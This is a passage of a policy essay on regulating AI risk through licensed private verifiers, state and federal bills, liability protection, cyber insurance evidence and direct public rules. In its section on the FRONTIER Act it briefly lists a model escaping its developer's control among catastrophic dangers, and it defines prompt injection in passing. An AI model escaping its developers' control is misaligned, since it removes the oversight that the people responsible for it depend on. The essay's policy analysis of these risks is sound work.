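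Companies would like this oversight to be cheap and undemanding, so the government audits the private regulators to check that they achieve the outcomes it set. A regulator should win customers if it finds a cheaper way to achieve those outcomes, but lose its license if it is cheap because it is lenient.

Clark and Hadfield want private regulators because they doubt that governments can pay for enough research into new ways to regulate. They point out that Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. A private regulator could also hold licenses in several countries and adapt its service to each, so governments wouldn't have to agree on a single global standard.

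### The technical and democratic deficits

Hadfield and Clark want to fix two problems with current AI rules. One, which they call the technical deficit, is that lawmakers can't turn broad aims into technical requirements fast enough. The European Union's AI Act, for example, leaves open how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Governments hope private standards bodies will supply the details, but so far those bodies have mostly produced standards like ISO/IEC 42001, which leave the technical choices to each company.

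The other problem is the democratic deficit. Even if standards bodies filled in the details, Hadfield and Clark don't think these bodies should make many of the choices involved. In 1836 a private body, the Franklin Institute, developed safety standards for steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats. Everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions, so there was little need for a vote. But people disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination by AI systems. ISO has published a report on statistical measures of bias, but elsewhere in the economy, courts and public regulators settle such disputes.

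Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public can't easily check the standards these committees write. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

In a regulatory market, public officials are meant to choose the result and private specialists to work out how to achieve it. But if the government asks for a "reasonably low" rate of accidents, the private regulator and the official who approves its methods end up deciding how many deaths are reasonable. The government can keep that decision by setting a numerical limit, but for many AI harms nobody knows what the number should be.

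### How a drone would pass through the system

Clark and Hadfield illustrate their model with commercial drones whose AI an attacker tries to fool. The following version uses made-up details and numbers.

Suppose a delivery company's drones use an AI model to recognize landing pads. Somebody discovers that painting a certain pattern on a road makes the model misidentify the road as a landing pad. The government sets a limit of one injury crash from such attacks per million flights.

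A private regulator proposes to run 10,000 simulated attacks on each type of drone, and to fail any type that lands in the wrong place more than 50 times. It has to convince the government that drones within this limit will also stay within the crash limit. Once it does, it gets its license, and the delivery company hires it.

In the first test, the drone lands in the wrong place 300 times. The company adds a second sensor, the number falls to 20, and the drone passes. The company may now fly it, as long as it reports every incident and repeats the test after any major change to the model.

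Later, the government compares the private regulator's verdicts with the drones' crash record. Suppose the drones it approved make 2 million flights and have eight injury crashes, when the limit allows about two. If they met the limit, the chance of eight or more crashes would be about 1 in 900, so bad luck is unlikely to be the cause. Perhaps attackers have found patterns that weren't among the 10,000. The government can make the private regulator improve its test or revoke its license, in which case the company would have to hire a rival.

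A prescriptive law might have required the second sensor instead. That would have worked until attackers learned to fool the sensor. Lawmakers would then have had to amend the law, while the private regulator could change its test the same week.

### What verified companies get in return

Hadfield and Clark would make companies buy oversight, whereas a voluntary system has to offer them a reward for accepting it. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose to meet the safety and security standards of a government-licensed private body. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. Developers that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose the protection.

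The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar model, in which a government licenses private bodies to check AI systems or developers against stated safety outcomes. Fathom calls these bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The bills Fathom has supported differ on whether verification is compulsory and what a company gains by passing.

A pass can help a company in court in several ways. It can give the company immunity, so that a victim can't win damages for the harms the immunity covers. It can create a rebuttable presumption, so that the court assumes the company is not liable, or was careful, unless the victim proves otherwise. A weaker option is to treat the pass as evidence, which the judge or jury weighs along with everything else.

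A presumption can come close to immunity if it is hard to rebut. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer did something on a list of serious wrongs, and that this caused the injury. The list includes reckless conduct, misleading the verifier, and failing to make a correction the verifier ordered, but not ordinary carelessness. If a developer carelessly overlooked a danger and the verifier missed it too, the victim would probably get no compensation.

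### State laws and bills

Connecticut has the most detailed law. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot program that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant lists the harms it will check for, proposes an acceptable level of risk for each, and explains how it will measure whether an AI model meets that level. According to Fathom, companies can choose whether to take part.

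A Connecticut company that passes verification can use the pass as evidence if somebody sues it over an injury or property damage, but only if the verifier had checked for that kind of harm. The company can't use the pass against the attorney general or a state agency, or if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction.

Ohio's *House Bill 628* (2026) would have the attorney general license verifiers, and companies could again choose whether to use them. The bill had committee hearings on March 3 and 11, 2026. Fathom testified in favor, and the witness list also includes Hadfield.

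Descriptions of California's SB 813 conflict because lawmakers rewrote the bill several times. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving "civil immunity" for harm caused by certified AI. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) include a version that presumed a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but lawmakers removed that presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the bill would still have created a state commission on AI safety standards, a provision lawmakers later removed.

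The governor signed a much milder law on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, although the summary at the top of the page still describes the abandoned commission. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for choosing IVOs, but it does not require anyone to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

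The same day, the governor signed a companion law that creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI called the California laws a step in the right direction but would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments. Virginia has so far chosen to study the idea.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for the largest developers of the most advanced AI models. It would apply to companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers.

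The bill concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Verifiers would also examine models that a developer uses only internally.

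A verifier would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't press for changes to a finished report before officials saw it. The developer would have two weeks to explain how it was responding to any problems, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether the response was good enough. The developer would also have to publish the report, with limited redactions.

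A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend use of the model. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for offenses such as not hiring a verifier or denying it access. But the bill's section on verification includes no fine for a developer that replies to the verifier's advice on time but doesn't follow it. Pressure to follow the advice would have to come from publicity, the threat of suspension, or the courts.

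LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, 2026. It was still pending there in September.

| Law or bill | Who licenses verifiers | Who pays them | What a pass earns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Department of Consumer Protection | Not specified | Evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage | Enacted; pilot starts October 2027 |
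| Ohio, House Bill 628 | Attorney general | Not specified | Rebuttable presumption against liability | Committee hearings in March 2026 |
| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The company under review may pay, at market rates | An audit is relevant in court but not conclusive | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The developer, which has to hire one | No protection from lawsuits | In committee in September 2026 |

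### Audits without licensed auditors

The audit requirements for AI developers in Illinois and New York don't involve licensing the auditors. The FRONTIER Act includes both an audit of this kind and an assessment by a licensed verifier.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would need relevant expertise and could have no financial interest in the developer, but wouldn't need a license. It would check whether the developer had followed its own published safety plan. Only the largest developers would need a licensed verifier, which would also judge whether the plan was good enough.

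A company with a weak plan could therefore get a perfect audit by following it. Unlicensed audits can still catch a company that breaks its promises, and they can start before any licensing office exists. But if an unlicensed auditor does a poor job, officials have no license to take away.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on this subject. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois and New York laws among the Act's targets. Connecticut's and California's programs might survive, because they don't require developers to do anything.

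### Who decides what is safe enough

None of these laws and bills creates the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark describe. Under Connecticut's law, each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the department decides whether to approve it, although Fathom's announcement of the law refers to safety standards "set by the state." Ohio's bill works the same way as Connecticut's law. This arrangement may help with the technical deficit, but private bodies would still propose how much risk is acceptable, which is a political decision.

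California's law requires even less of the government. The agency must judge whether a verifier is competent and independent, but it doesn't have to specify how safe an AI system must be.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it is compulsory and contains a public standard. It requires developers to take enough precautions that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but that standard is easy to meet. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law.

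Because this standard weighs a model's expected harm against its benefits, it allows more danger from more useful models. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so it passes. A $100 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the model would still pass without it unless the Under Secretary's rules required more. A court deciding whether the developer was negligent would be more likely to ask why it hadn't taken such a cheap precaution.

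### How a verifier can lose its license

A verifier that can lose its license has a reason to be strict with the companies that hire it, though this may not be enough when those companies also pay it. Lawmakers have to decide what should happen when an AI system that passed verification later causes harm.

Ohio's bill would have the attorney general revoke a verifier's license if any system it had approved caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent. Suppose a verifier has approved 200 applications, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing such harm. Even if everyone considers that risk acceptable, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will cause harm that year. The attorney general could give the verifier a chance to fix the problem first if the public interest required it. Without that chance, a verifier's safest strategy would be to approve only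 a few harmless products.

Connecticut's rule is more forgiving. The department can withdraw approval if a harm reveals a serious weakness in the verifier's methods. It can also act if the verifier isn't really independent, breaks the program's conditions or runs a misleading process.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified failed to meet the safety standard. The verifier could keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution, but the developer had failed to carry it out. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing. It might also lead them to report every problem they could imagine, which would make the important ones harder to find.

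The license matters even more in this bill because victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue a verifier. They would have to prove that its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A careless verifier could therefore lose its business but would not have to pay for the damage.

California's agency has to consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity when it writes its rules for suspending IVOs. The list doesn't include harm caused by a system that an IVO approved. The agency can also consider an IVO's competence, but one that keeps perfect records might be hard to remove even if its tests are useless.

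A government may also hesitate to punish a verifier it can't replace. Connecticut will approve at most five verifiers. Perhaps only two or three organizations can properly assess the largest AI developers, and if one of them lost its license, its customers might have nobody else to hire. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report on how many verifiers there are and whether they can meet demand.

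### Can anyone tell whether the outcome was met?

The government can leave methods to a private regulator only if it can later find out whether they worked. It can do this for drones because they fly often and crashes are easy to count. If approved drones made 3 million flights without an injury crash, the government could be about 95 percent confident that they met the limit of one per million.

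If the government instead allowed one catastrophe per thousand years of an AI developer's operation, it would need about 3,000 such years without a catastrophe to be equally confident. Five developers would take 600 years to accumulate that record.

For rare disasters, verifiers therefore have to measure something else and hope that it predicts the outcome. Ohio's bill calls for applicants to provide measurements that are "reasonable proxies" for acceptable safety. One proxy might be how often a model helps testers who ask about biological weapons. But a model can do well on such a test and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover.

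A rule that a model must score 95 percent on a particular test is also close to prescriptive regulation, even if a private verifier writes it. Licensed verifiers would still have an advantage, because they can change a bad test quickly. In Ohio, a verifier could adopt a new method as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject it. So for catastrophes, licensed verifiers mostly offer a faster way to write technical rules, but the government still can't judge the rules by their results.

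Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues for a market of verifiers partly because AI is "hard to measure," and he wants them to be "accountable for real-world outcomes." Even if AI is hard to measure, verifiers can be judged on common harms, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, because complaints and injuries accumulate quickly, but this doesn't work for catastrophes, which are rare.

Competition makes this problem worse. The model that would bring $50 billion of benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe meets the FRONTIER Act's standard if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent. If one verifier estimates that chance at 1 percent and another at 10 percent, the developer will want to hire the first, though both may be competent and honest. Even if the true chance is 10 percent a year, nine years out of ten will pass without a catastrophe, and the lenient verifier will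 seem to have been right.

Connecticut's officials will face a smaller version of this problem. They must evaluate the pilot program by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then they will know how many companies took part and whether the verifiers did what they promised, but probably not whether verified systems cause less harm.

Hadfield and Clark don't think regulatory markets will work everywhere. These markets look most promising where harms are common enough to count and where attackers or technology change too quickly for fixed rules.

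### The cost of legal protection

Weil and Arnold's warning about safe harbors applies when passing a verifier's checks protects a company from lawsuits, because the company then has less reason to take precautions that the verifier didn't require. In the earlier example, an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 million of harm, and a $300,000 safeguard would halve this chance. If the verifier doesn't require the safeguard, a company that can afford to pay for the harm has less reason to add it with this protection than without it.

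The safeguard's value to the company depends on how likely a court is to make the company pay. The percentages in this table are illustrative and are based on the assumption that the safeguard doesn't affect the court's decision.

| Legal effect of a pass | Chance that the company has to pay after an accident | Value of the safeguard to the company | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
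| None | 80 percent | $400,000 | Yes |
| Evidence in court | 70 percent | $350,000 | Yes |
| Presumption that is hard to rebut | 10 percent | $50,000 | No |
| Immunity | 0 | Nothing | No |

Even letting a company use a pass as evidence in court could protect it too much. If the pass reduced the company's chance of having to pay to less than 60 percent, the company would no longer buy the safeguard. Insurers would also have less reason to inspect the company, since they would have fewer claims to pay.

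The best argument for legal protection is that few companies will volunteer for a demanding inspection if they get nothing in return. A verifier may also require precautions that companies wouldn't take just to avoid lawsuits. If those precautions prevent more harm than companies cause by being less careful once they're protected, the public is safer overall. But victims of the accidents that still happen are worse off, because they can't collect damages.

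This exchange works badly for the developer with $10 billion in assets and a 1 percent annual chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. Suppose a verifier would require the $100 million precaution that halves the chance. Complete immunity would save the developer at most the $100 million a year it expects to lose from liability, and a presumption would save it less. The precaution alone would use up that saving, so once the developer also paid the verifier's fee, it would be worse off than if it had stayed out.

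A developer with $200 billion would join. Under strict liability, it would take the precaution anyway, because doing so would save it $500 million a year. Immunity would then relieve it of the remaining $500 million in expected damages and leave victims to bear that loss. In this example, legal protection doesn't make the rich developer any safer and isn't enough to attract the poorer one.

Compulsory verification avoids this problem because the government doesn't have to persuade anyone to join. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable laws in place, and the summary from Trahan's office lists no protection from lawsuits for developers. A developer would have to satisfy its verifier and would still have a financial reason to prevent dangers the verifier missed, at least up to the amount it could pay.

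For ordinary harms, Connecticut's pilot should show how large a reward companies need to volunteer. Its evaluators may consider how widely the industry took part, although the law doesn't require them to. If many companies volunteer just for the chance to use a pass as evidence, Ohio would have little reason to offer a presumption.

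## The case for direct public rules

Compulsory insurance and licensed verifiers both leave private companies to decide which precautions an AI developer must take. Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, want governments to set more of the requirements themselves, before any harm occurs. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. Their main evidence is the history of cyber insurance.

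That history is a fair test of Weil's and Trout's plans, because a law created much of the demand for insurance. In 2002 California became the first US state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. People who learned of these breaches began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In 2015 the average company with a breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs, more than the $990,000 it spent on detection and investigation.

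Officials hoped that insurers would then improve security by learning from claims which protections worked, offering discounts for them, and updating their requirements every year, whereas a new regulation could take many years. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to grow the market.

Cyber insurance did grow, which is why Abraham and Sharkey see it as a model for AI insurance. But Schwarcz and Wolff say it did little for security. CSIS agrees, although it wants more AI insurance. It says the cyber market matured without developing a way to check customers that would let insurers "discipline risk rather than merely price it."

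### Questionnaires and crude prices

Cyber insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires to judge a customer's security. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it uses multi-factor authentication even if some old accounts lack it. Finding such mistakes takes specialists and access to the company's systems. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that brokers and customers press insurers to keep these checks quick, and an insurer that insists on more can lose the customer to a rival. Woods and Böhme, whose study appears in ComplexDiscovery's *An Economical Impact?*, blame the quick checks on an oversupply of insurance and on insurers' ignorance of which security measures work.

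Most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Suppose two retailers of the same size each pay $50,000 a year, and one of them halves its chance of a breach. Its premium stays at $50,000, but its insurer expects to pay half as much in claims, so the insurer gets much of the benefit.

Crude pricing also left insurers unprepared for a surge in 2019 and 2020 in ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays the attacker. Insurers then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

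*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an insurers' association, contains some of the best evidence on pricing. It describes US cyber policies that one large broker sold between 2019 and 2022. Security firms scan companies from outside and give them scores that help predict attacks, but these scores had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers relied more on what applicants said about themselves, and controlled their risk mainly by limiting how much cover they sold.

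Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on some basic controls. Pain and Romanosky give examples. The insurer Coalition runs decoy systems to attract hackers, then warns its customers about the hackers' methods. Allianz refused to cover an airport that, among other weaknesses, lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access. A refusal like that can improve security even if the insurer doesn't know how much the missing control should add to the premium.

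The pricing data end in 2022, so they may miss some of this improvement. But an outside scan can't show how a company has set up its internal network, and Pain and Romanosky still conclude that insurers struggle to tell safer customers from riskier ones.

Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. This would be useful if insurers knew which protections worked. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they do, because experts agree on little beyond the general value of testing, audits and transparency.

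### Whether insured companies have fewer breaches

None of this evidence measures whether insurance reduces breaches. The closest thing to a direct test is Marsh's *MythBusters*, a short summary of research by the insurance broker and the University of St. Gallen. *MythBusters* uses more than ten years of records on clients with less than $1 billion in revenue. It matched companies whose risk had followed similar trends and found no statistically significant difference in how often those that bought cyber insurance and those that didn't suffered ransomware attacks.

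Marsh, which earns money by arranging insurance, presents this as good news because some people feared insurance would attract attackers. But it is disappointing for anyone who hoped insurers would make their customers safer. The study doesn't prove that insurance has no effect, since a benefit could be too small to detect, or better security could cancel out extra attention from criminals. Still, Trout's net regulatory effect ought to show up in figures like these, and so far it hasn't.

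Survey results are more favorable to insurers. In one survey by Sophos, 76 percent of companies said they had spent more on security in order to apply for cover. However, Sophos sells security products, and higher spending does not necessarily mean fewer breaches.

Good security controls seem to reduce cyber incidents. Their effect is hard to measure because many companies buy protection only after an attack, which can make protected companies look more prone to incidents. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* used Israeli companies' answers about a cybersecurity directive to get around this problem, and found that controls reduced the chance of an incident. If insurers make companies adopt controls they would otherwise have skipped, breaches should fall, but nobody has yet measured insurers' effect on controls and the resulting effect on breaches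 together.

### Insurance and ransom payments

Many cyber policies cover ransoms, and paying is sometimes the cheapest choice for the insurer. If restoring a company's files would cost $3 million and the attacker wants $1 million, the insurer saves $2 million by paying. But the ransom also helps fund attacks on other companies, many of which have a different insurer or none.

French officials raised this concern, and in 2021 the insurer AXA said it would stop selling new policies in France that covered ransoms, according to Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*. It isn't clear that insurance makes victims pay more often, and the 65 specialists interviewed for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, by Cartwright and colleagues, were divided on the question.

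Perdikakis's theoretical model shows that insurance can raise or lower the most a company will pay in ransom, depending on what the policy covers. Suppose a company will lose $10 million if it refuses to pay a ransom. Without insurance, it will pay up to $10 million. If its policy contributes $6 million to a ransom and nothing if it refuses, it will pay up to $16 million, and an attacker who has read the policy will demand that much. If the policy instead pays $7 million towards the cost of refusing, the company will pay no more than $3 million.

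In general, the largest ransom a company will pay is b + Mr − Mb, where b is its loss from refusing, Mr is what the insurer contributes to a ransom, and Mb is what the insurer pays if the company refuses. Insurance can therefore weaken attackers by making it easier for companies to refuse them.

An insurance policy is best at keeping ransom demands down when attackers know what it covers. When they have to guess, it is less effective, and ransom cover can then make things worse for companies that are short of cash, because it lets them pay ransoms they otherwise couldn't afford. Perdikakis finds that a legal cap on ransom cover can leave companies better off and attackers worse off. An insurer that cut this cover on its own might lose customers, so a rule for all insurers could limit ransom cover where competition probably wouldn't.

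### How insurers profit from missing evidence

After a cybersecurity breach, a lawyer often takes charge of the investigation, and the insurer usually pays for it. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. Lawyers often tell investigators not to write down how the attackers got in, because people who sue the company might obtain the document. About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed said they normally asked for no final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

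Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the company makes only three, victims of the next breach can use the list as evidence of negligence. But without a list, the company's security staff find it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements, and employees who join later may never learn what went wrong.

Insurers could use breach investigators' reports to find out which protections work, but they almost never receive one. Most accept this because they also have to pay if the insured company loses in court. Some fear that demanding more would drive customers away. Lawyers who specialize in breaches and get much of their work from insurers were particularly likely to insist that investigators write no report.

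Avoiding a written report on a breach can be profitable for an insurer even when it makes another breach more likely. Suppose a breach does $5 million of harm to a company's customers, who have a 60 percent chance of winning in court with a written report and a 20 percent chance without one. Avoiding the report saves the insurer an expected $2 million.

Suppose the company also learns less from the breach, so its chance of another next year is 4 percent instead of 2 percent. The expected harm to its customers that year doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. But if there is no report next time either, the insurer's expected bill falls from $60,000 to $40,000. The insurer saves money in both years, while customers suffer more breaches and recover less of their losses.

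Trout accepts that this happens and considers public policy the only real remedy, through laws that require disclosure and make it clearer who is liable. Schwarcz and colleagues would keep the investigation confidential but make companies disclose specific evidence about how the breach happened. So both sides of the argument over insurance want the law to require companies to disclose information.

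### How far the comparison with AI goes

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more trouble with AI. AI systems are harder to inspect than ordinary computer networks. AI's role in an incident may also stay hidden. If a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, for instance, the victim and its insurer may never find out. Because many kinds of insurance policy cover AI losses, insurers also have less chance to build expertise in one place.

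Some AI risks may be easier to insure. Self-driving cars crash in public and often enough to provide useful data, so insurers may be able to predict those losses well. Insurers have also sold narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance for years. But neither example helps much with the risk that a model might give advice to a terrorist.

The record of cyber insurance is stronger evidence against some AI insurance plans than others. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers, and few policies are large enough to pay for a thorough inspection. The broad mandate that Trout opposes would have the same problems, but the narrow one Trout prefers would mostly avoid them, because its single insurer could afford thorough inspections and would have no competitor with looser requirements.

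The record is good evidence that neither voluntary AI insurance nor a requirement that everyone buy a small policy will do much for safety by itself. It is much weaker evidence against a mutual insurer.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even an insurer that could price AI risk perfectly would have no authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and courts would award $10 million for each death. The expected damages are $100 million a year. An insurer might cover the system for $150 million a year, and a developer that earned more than that from it would pay. Many of the people at risk might refuse to accept the danger for any amount of money, but neither company needs their consent.

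The democratic objection to private regulation is that specialists can estimate how likely an AI system is to kill someone, but deciding whether its benefits justify that risk is a political choice. Hadfield and Clark object to private standards bodies on similar grounds.

Only a limit can rule out a risk that the public finds unacceptable, because a rich enough company can go on paying for liability and insurance. Supporters of insurance can answer that the public has some influence, since courts and elected lawmakers decide who is liable, how much victims receive and how much cover a developer must buy. But these decisions set the price of taking a risk and don't prohibit it.

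Regulation by officials can also be undemocratic, since a vague law leaves the same choice to civil servants or a standards committee. The objection is therefore best understood as a demand that elected lawmakers set the limits openly. Lawmakers could still hire private specialists to check whether companies comply.

### What public rules can and can't do

A regulator can block the release of a dangerous system before it hurts anyone. A rule that requires a certain precaution before release works even on the developer with $10 billion, which would otherwise turn the precaution down. It also works if victims could never prove who harmed them, or if the developer's founders wrongly believe the danger is tiny. When every developer must obey the same rule, none loses customers to a rival by complying.

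If insurance were compulsory, an insurer could also stop the release by refusing cover, but its only financial reason to refuse would be the losses it might have to pay, which are capped at its policy limit.

Governments can also demand information that companies would rather keep private, whereas an insurer can only ask its own customers. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to start by requiring audits, tests and reports of AI incidents. They welcome California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. But they note that it caps the penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A fine of that size would barely affect a leading developer, so the law has to rely mostly on publicity.

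Public rules are often slow. The United States passed a federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, twenty years after California's law on data breaches. In October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff expected mandatory reporting to begin in 2026. They blame the delay on officials who waited for insurers to collect the data, which is a good reason to start earlier with AI. But reporting was still years away after Congress acted, and a rule that took that long to write could describe AI models that nobody uses anymore.

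Regulators also know less about AI than developers do. Trout points out that a public agency would find AI risk as hard to judge as an insurer would, because almost all the experts work in the AI industry. Schwarcz and Wolff largely accept this and expect regulators to make mistakes.

Those mistakes can be expensive. If a regulator made five developers each spend $100 million on a safeguard that didn't work, the rule would waste $500 million and might make everyone overconfident. An insurer that chose the wrong safeguard would have to pay more claims, which would give it a reason to change its mind. An agency loses no money when it makes the same mistake, and it may need years to amend the rule.

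The case for direct rules is stronger for some powers than for others. A regulator can demand test results, or block a model that has clearly failed, without knowing the best way to build a safe one. It needs to know much more before it tells every developer which safeguards to install.

### The European Union as a test

The European Union has relied more heavily than most governments on direct rules. Its AI Act sorts AI systems by how risky they seem and imposes duties before anyone gets hurt. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) presents the Act as an example of the preventive approach.

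Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine the companies that provide them (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion.

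The power to keep a model off the market is more useful than a fine against a developer with few assets, because even a company that could never pay for a catastrophe wants European customers. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how well it will use them.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, have been slower to take effect. Many of them were due to apply from August 2026, including the duty to look for foreseeable risks and act on them. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission proposed a delay partly because the technical standards, which private bodies write, weren't ready.

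The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's behavior. Both measures would have made it harder for companies to escape liability by hiding their mistakes, as they often do after cyberattacks.

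Europeans can still sue under national law, and the EU's revised product liability rules cover software, though mainly for injuries and damaged property. Someone denied a loan because of a faulty AI system is in a weaker position, because the Act's high-risk duties don't yet bind the lender and the applicant may be unable to get the evidence needed to win in court. The lender's insurer then faces few claims, so it has little reason to ask how the system works. Delays in public rules do more damage when victims can't easily sue, so the EU made its postponement more harmful by dropping the directive.

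## Can AI risk be measured well enough to price or certify?

Insurers, licensed verifiers and public regulators must all judge how dangerous AI systems are, but they need to measure different things. An insurer can stay in business if it correctly estimates the total claims from its customers. To reward customers for safeguards, it must also tell the safer ones from the riskier ones. A verifier has to show that the risk from one system is within a fixed limit.

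Someone may be able to price AI risk, compare the safety of two systems, or certify that a system meets a safety standard without being able to do the other two. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and correctly expects $50 million of claims a year. It can charge each company $50,000 plus a share of the insurer's own costs without knowing anything about the companies' safeguards. A tester who runs the same attacks on two of the agents might find that one fails half as often as the other, but still not know how often either will cause a loss in real use. Neither could certify that an agent causes fewer than one serious accident in a million tasks.

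| Decision | Measurement needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much an insurer charges its customers in total | Total claims, and how much worse than average a year could be | Which customers are careful |
| Which customers get a discount | Which companies are riskier, and roughly by how much | Whether any of them is safe enough |
| Whether a verifier or regulator approves a system | Whether its risk is below the limit | How it compares with other systems |
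| Whether a court finds a developer negligent | Whether one precaution would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost | The total risk from the system |

### What a crude price can do

Insurers can discourage some dangerous uses of AI even if they know only the average risk. Suppose AI agents that do a certain kind of job cause an average of $5 of harm to outsiders per job. The law makes the companies that use them pay for that harm, and an insurer charges $5 a job to cover it. A company that earns $3 a job from its agent will stop using it, and one that earns $8 will keep using it. If both agents cause the average amount of harm, both decisions are right, and the insurer doesn't have to inspect anything.

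This is why Trout thinks crude premiums would help even if insurers can't judge a developer's safeguards. They would help most if competition is pushing companies to deploy AI too widely. But charging every company an average premium also drives out some careful ones. If a company earns $3 a job and its safeguards have cut the expected harm to $1, its work is worth doing, but it will stop if the premium is $5 a job.

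Most insurers don't yet charge for AI even this crudely. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, ordinary policies for technology companies set premiums by revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims. A company that gives ten times as much work to AI agents pays no more unless its revenue or staff also grows. If it replaces some of its staff with agents, its premium might even fall. To discourage risky activity, insurers would at least have to count the tasks agents perform or the money agents handle.

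### The nine criteria for insurability

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers want | The association's concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Unless somebody checks a system's output methodically, it is hard to tell whether its failures are random |
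| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the worst case | Bad code or misuse could cause disruption across whole industries |
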